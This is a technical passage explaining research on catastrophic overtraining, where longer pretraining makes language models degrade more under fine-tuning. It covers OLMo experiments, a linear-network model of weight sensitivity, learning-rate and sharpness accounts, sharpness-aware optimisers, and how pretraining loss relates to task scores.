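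After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by about 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. It did no better than a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. When the model was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, its scores on images kept improving with more pretraining, but its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell.

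A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such drop. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model began to decline at about 2,500. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, which nobody has established, the larger model would need over 17 trillion tokens before it began to decline.

The saved copies came from a single training run, so the later ones had also trained at a lower learning rate. To separate the effect of more text from that of a lower learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The more text a model had trained on, the more the same amount of noise hurt it. At first the base model improved faster than this sensitivity grew,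 so the noisy model improved too. Later the sensitivity grew faster, and the noisy model got worse with more text. After fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, performance also improved and then got worse as pretraining text increased. Tuning the learning rate for each model removed the decline on some tasks but not on others.

A simple linear network shows how more training can increase sensitivity to noise in the weights. The network has two layers, each a d × d matrix of weights, and it learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also puts weight of size √σ in each layer. If random noise of variance γ² is added to the weights, each layer's noise is multiplied by the other layer's weight, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ on average. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this increase is 0.5σ. Learning a feature of strength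 0.6 then lowers the loss by 0.36 and raises it by 0.30, while learning one of strength 0.4 lowers it by 0.16 and raises it by 0.20. Learning any feature weaker than 0.5 therefore makes the noisy network worse, even though it improves the network without noise. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. Penalizing changes to the weights can delay the decline, but the network then learns the new task less well.

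### Replications and replies

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with two instruction datasets. The decline was smaller when the training objective changed gradually from predicting web text to following instructions, or when some web text stayed in the fine-tuning data. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make some language models less stable under fine-tuning, though it made small image models more stable.

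Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, dispute the idea that the amount of text alone is responsible. They blame the falling learning rate, which lets a model settle in a sharper region, where the loss rises steeply if the weights move. For a small change to the weights,

rise in loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction.

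If the curvature doubles, the same fine-tuning step does twice the damage. Rofin and colleagues measured sharpness by adding noise to saved copies of several models. For two of these models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. Fine-tuning also began to do much more damage to SmolLM at that point.

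This timing is strong evidence, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it is a correlation. It also doesn't explain why the small controlled models became more sensitive when trained on more text, since all of them ended with a learning rate of zero. But longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, so both accounts could be partly right.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same group as the original study, so it is not an independent replication. The group trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters and again found that sensitivity grows with the amount of text. They also tried an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss surface by minimising the loss at slightly altered weights. In a model with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on program code raised the loss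 on web text by about 0.1 with this optimiser, instead of 0.5. Raising the learning rate, or shortening the final phase in which it is lowered, also helped, even when it made the base model worse.

They also trained OLMo-2-1B, a newer model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, on a further 50 billion tokens with each optimiser. Before fine-tuning, the flat-region version was slightly worse, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2. It lost 31% less of its score than the other version when fine-tuned on mathematics problems, but had no advantage after fine-tuning on music data. More pretraining does not have to make a model fragile, but choosing the recipe with the lowest pretraining loss may produce a fragile one.

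### From loss to particular tasks

Finzi and colleagues report that models improve steadily on most individual tasks as their pretraining loss falls. *EvoLM* (2025) cites similar evidence from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, but notes that the evidence mainly concerns base models. It also cites work in which gains from fine-tuning depended more on model size than on the amount of pretraining data.

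The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small improvement can hide large differences between them. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, but the reduction ranged from about 3% on mathematics problems to 16% on old books. Jurassic-1, which has more than twice as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on about a fifth as much text, had a lower loss than Chinchilla on the mathematics problems and chat logs, but a higher loss on the other parts where both had scores.

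Springer and colleagues cite studies in which models with the same pretraining loss but different architectures performed differently on later tasks, and others in which performance on particular tasks fell and then rose as models grew. To predict how a model will do on a task, a developer can fit a curve to scores on that task measured after fine-tuning. Extrapolating from that curve still means assuming that the trend continues beyond the largest model tested.
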